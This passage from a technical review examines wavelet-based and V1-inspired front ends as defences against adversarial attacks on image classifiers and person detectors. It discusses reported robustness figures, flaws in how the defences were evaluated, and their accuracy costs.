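| One gradient step | 42.0% | 85.4% |
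| 1,000 gradient steps | 6.3% | 75.0% |
| PGD from 100 random starting points | 5.1% | 61.0% |

The defense still offered protection against attacks adapted to it, but its apparent robustness fell by 24 points as the attack improved. An earlier paper by the same group, *Combating Adversarial Attacks Using Sparse Representations* (2018), reported 84.0% at the larger limit of 0.25, using a weaker attack.

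MNIST is also an easy test for this kind of defence. Its digits are nearly black and white, so rounding each pixel to 0 or 1 would remove most perturbations of 0.2. Photographs contain texture that a few dozen wavelets can't represent, and Gopalakrishnan and colleagues leave larger datasets to future work.

### VOneNet

In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) based their fixed filters on biology. They first compared 30 networks with recordings from 102 neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) of macaque monkeys. Networks that predicted the recordings better were also more accurate under weak attacks. The correlation was 0.85, or 0.73 without the three adversarially trained networks.

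They then built VOneNet, which replaces a CNN's first block with a model of V1. It has three stages:

1. A bank of 512 Gabor filters covers the image. The researchers drew their orientations, frequencies and sizes at random from distributions measured in monkeys.
2. Half of the channels act as "simple cells", which set negative responses to zero. The other half act as "complex cells", which add the squared responses of two filters a quarter of a cycle apart. Like the modulus in scattering, this measures the strength of a local wave whatever its phase.
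3. Every response receives Gaussian noise with a variance equal to its strength, as in real neurons, both in training and at test time.

Training adjusts only the later layers. On a benchmark that combined gradient attacks with common corruptions, VOneNets beat the corresponding ordinary networks by 18% and the best competing defence by 3%.

The researchers adapted their attacks to the noise by averaging ten gradients at every step. They confirmed that larger attacks reduced accuracy to zero and that more steps made the attacks stronger. The evaluation's weakness is that its attacks were small, changing each pixel by at most 1/255. One competing network was adversarially trained at 4/255, but the comparison didn't test it at that size.

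Noise explains a large part of the gain in robustness, but not all of it. Dapello and colleagues found that noise without the V1 filters helped less, and that combining the two improved robustness by more than the sum of their separate effects. Much of the gain also remained when they switched the noise off during the attack. Since there was then no noise to confuse the attacker, the later layers must have learned something more robust. The paper's NeurIPS (2020) reviewers also judged the noise to be the most beneficial component, but had some concerns about the methods for assessing robustness.

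In one ablation, removing the high-frequency Gabor filters made the network less robust to gradient attacks and more robust to blur, according to the survey *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024). If reliance on high frequencies were the main cause of vulnerability to attacks, we would expect removing these filters to make the network more robust to attacks. The improvement under blur is expected, since blur destroys the input to those filters.

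### Testing VOneNet at the standard attack size

Su and Kempe retested the V1 front end on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with a small CNN behind it, and compared it with scattering. They also varied the noise. In the table, "fixed" noise has the same standard deviation for every response, while "scaled" noise grows with the response:

| Front end | Noise | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | None | 64.4% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
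| V1 | Fixed, 0.35 | 63.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |
| V1 | Scaled as in neurons | 58.7% | 9.5% | 27.6% |
| Scattering | Scaled | 58.6% | 4.1% | 22.9% |
| Scattering | Fixed, 0.10 | 56.3% | 20.7% | 39.8% |
| Scattering | Fixed, 0.35 | 36.0% | 23.0% | 33.5% |
| None, adversarial training | None | 58.1% | 31.5% | 26.2% |

Neither set of filters gives useful robustness without noise, and the original V1 front end with noise gets 9.5% accuracy under PGD, about the same as guessing.

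The AutoAttack scores for the noisy networks are suspect. AutoAttack should lower accuracy at least as much as PGD does, and it does so on the adversarially trained network, but in most rows the noisy networks score 10 to 19 points higher under AutoAttack than under PGD. This suggests that the noise interfered with the attack. The PGD scores are better upper limits on the noisy networks' robustness, and under PGD the adversarially trained network is still clearly more robust at a similar clean accuracy.

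Su and Kempe's conclusion that wavelets with simple noise beat the biological model rests on noise levels that are not comparable. Fixed noise of 0.35 lowered the V1 network's clean accuracy by about one point and the scattering network's by 40 points, so it must have been far weaker relative to the V1 responses. With scaled noise and almost equal clean accuracy, the V1 front end did better, at 9.5% against 4.1%. A fair test would adjust the noise until both networks had the same clean accuracy, then compare them across several noise levels.

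Other studies also suggest that biological detail isn't essential for adversarial robustness. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* compares two versions of AlexNet, an early CNN, one with a V1 front end and one with anti-aliased downsampling. Both were more robust than the standard network, by similar amounts. In *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, adding the V1 front end to networks trained on blurred images did not significantly change how well they recognised filtered images. By contrast, *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) argues that such front ends improve robustness only if they match V1's responses. It tests common corruptions, so its conclusion may hold for those but not for attacks.

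Biology doesn't fully determine the filters' image frequencies either. Neuroscientists measure V1 frequencies in cycles per degree of visual angle, so converting them to cycles per image requires assuming how many degrees the image spans. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) assumes that a TinyImageNet picture spans 2 degrees and limits the filters to between 0.5 and 11.3 cycles per degree, or 1 to 22.6 cycles per image. Assuming 8 degrees, as VOneNet does for ImageNet, would have multiplied the cycles per image by four.

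### Wavelet layers inside the network

Wavelets can also replace a layer deeper in the network. Yan and colleagues added what they call wavelet average pooling to a wide residual network and trained it adversarially. The layer applies a Haar transform to each feature map and averages the four resulting bands:

$$\tfrac14\,(W_{LL}+W_{LH}+W_{HL}+W_{HH})$$

With standard Haar filters, this formula keeps only the first pixel of each two-by-two patch and halves it, although they present it as a way of balancing low and high frequencies. The patch in the section on attribution had pixel values 0.9, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.3, and coefficients 1.0, 0.6, 0 and 0.2. A quarter of the coefficients' sum is 0.45, half of the first pixel. The other three pixels cancel, as they do in any patch. The layer therefore subsamples its input without any protection against aliasing.

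The results are consistent with a layer that does very little:

| CIFAR-10, limit 0.031 per pixel | Clean | PGD | Targeted gradient attack from AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best comparable adversarial training | 87.3% | 54.5% | 51.6% |
| With wavelet average pooling | 87.3% | 54.8% | 51.8% |

The layer's gain of 0.3 points under PGD is smaller than the variation between runs of the network without it (0.65 points). Yan and colleagues also tested both networks against adapted attacks, and the scores were again close. These attacks were an adequate test, and the layer showed hardly any benefit.

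Wavelet convolutions are designed to let each unit respond to a larger part of the image. The layer uses a wavelet transform to split a feature map into bands, applies a small learned kernel to each band and then inverts the transform. After three Haar levels, each coefficient summarises an area eight pixels wide, so a 5×5 kernel covers 40×40 pixels. Using 5×5 kernels on all four bands at all three levels takes 300 weights per channel, compared with 1,600 for an ordinary 40×40 kernel. The transform is linear and invertible, so it neither removes a perturbation nor hides gradients from an attacker, and any robustness would have to come from the learned kernels.

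### Finding adversarial patches with wavelets

An attacker who can't edit the camera's image can still print a pattern and carry it. In a patch attack, the pattern fills a limited area, such as a sign or part of a T-shirt. In a texture attack, it covers the whole garment. The attacker can make these patterns as bold as they like. The sparse front end is unsuited to these attacks because it keeps the largest coefficients, and a bold patch produces large ones.

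Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, treat large wavelet coefficients as suspicious. Their defence, Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD), protects software that detects people in images. It takes a three-level Haar transform of the image and blurs the places where the detail coefficients exceed a threshold. An adversarially trained detector then examines four versions of the image, one unblurred and three blurred using masks from one, two or three levels, and ASD merges the results. The unblurred version limits the harm if a mask covers a whole person by mistake.

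The researchers designed three attacks specifically against ASD. The first follows gradients through the blur and the detector. The second also penalises large wavelet coefficients, and the third limits the patch's contrast so that it stays below the threshold. The scores are average precision, a measure of how completely and correctly the detector finds people, with 100 as the maximum:

| Attack on a printed patch | ASD, ordinary detector | ASD, adversarially trained detector |
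|---|---|---|
| Gradients through the defence | 71.7 | 90.0 |
| Penalty on wavelet coefficients | 71.9 | 88.0 |
| Limited contrast | 58.8 | 92.7 |

The undefended detector scored 37.0, and the adversarially trained one without ASD scored 55.5. Combining ASD with adversarial training helps against the low-contrast patch, for example, which evades the wavelet mask and fools the ordinary detector, but the adversarially trained detector resists it.

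With the adversarially trained detector, ASD also raised scores against a T-shirt patch (from 9.6 to 62.0), an unrestricted clothing texture (29.1 to 70.1) and a camouflage texture (39.6 to 54.6). The gain was smallest for camouflage, whose limited colours keep its coefficients small. ASD averaged 68.7 across these three attacks and the printed patch, 21.7 points above the best competing defence.

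The theoretical argument for combining the two defences relies on a false converse. Zhang, Chang and colleagues prove that changing each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$ changes the coefficients at level $i$ by at most $2^i\varepsilon$. They then infer that an attacker who keeps the coefficients small must also keep the pixel changes small enough for adversarial training to handle. But a plain black patch has no detail coefficients except at its border, and it can change pixels by their full range. The two defences also leave some sizes of change uncovered, because the detector had trained against changes of 8/255, while the low-contrast patch could use a range of 43/255.

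A smooth pattern that varies only over distances well above eight pixels could therefore escape the mask. The attack with the penalty favours such patterns, but the researchers tried only one penalty strength. A stronger test would restrict the patch to frequencies that the three levels miss. The mask's hard threshold also has no useful gradient, so an attack that replaced it with a gradual one might do better. The gains in these tests are large, but they don't guarantee robustness to such attacks.

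This defence depends on a localised basis. When the researchers replaced the wavelets with a Fourier or cosine transform of the whole image, the score against the printed patch fell to about 55, the same as without ASD. This is one of the clearest cases in which a localised basis does something that Fourier waves can't, though a cosine transform of small blocks might also have worked.

A test on videos of people in adversarial clothes is less informative. The trained detector scored 99 and 100 against the two textures on its own, and 100 against both with ASD. The clothes were designed to fool an undefended detector, so the attack wasn't adapted to either defence.

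### Accuracy costs and small datasets

Noise is the part of these front ends that most reduces clean accuracy. In Su and Kempe's experiment, adding enough noise to the scattering network to raise its accuracy under PGD by 21 points lowered its clean accuracy by 20 points. Dapello and colleagues describe VOneNet's accuracy on clean ImageNet images as largely intact, but they tested it against much smaller attacks than Su and Kempe used.

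The sparse front end lowered clean MNIST accuracy only from 99.3% to 99.0%. *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers* (2018) reports a slight gain, from 98.2% to 98.6%, for a linear classifier that separates 3s from 7s. Accuracy would probably drop more on photographs, because they are much less sparse than digits.

ASD barely changed the detector's score on clean pictures of people. On COCO, a broader collection of everyday scenes, average precision under a stricter measure fell from 0.374 to 0.349. Its main drawback is that processing each image takes 56.8 milliseconds instead of 22.5. A version with a single mask took 23.3 milliseconds and still scored 78.9 against the printed patch.

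Fixed filters are most useful when training data are scarce. A learned first layer needs examples to learn edges and scales, and many distorted copies of an object to learn to ignore small distortions. Scattering builds in both the filters and the tolerance to distortion. Bruna and Mallat reported the best results at the time on handwritten digits and textures, using fixed filters and a simple classifier. Su and Kempe cite Tramer and Boneh (2021), who found that scattering features gave a better balance between privacy and accuracy in differentially private training. Such training hides the influence of each example, which limits what a network can learn from its data.

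The advantage shrinks with more data. In the comparison by Yan and colleagues, a scattering network with fixed wavelets reached 91.3% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, an ordinary wide residual network reached 90.0%, and a scattering network with wavelets adapted during training reached 93.1%. On CIFAR-100, the fixed scattering network reached 69.0% and the ordinary network 68.7%.
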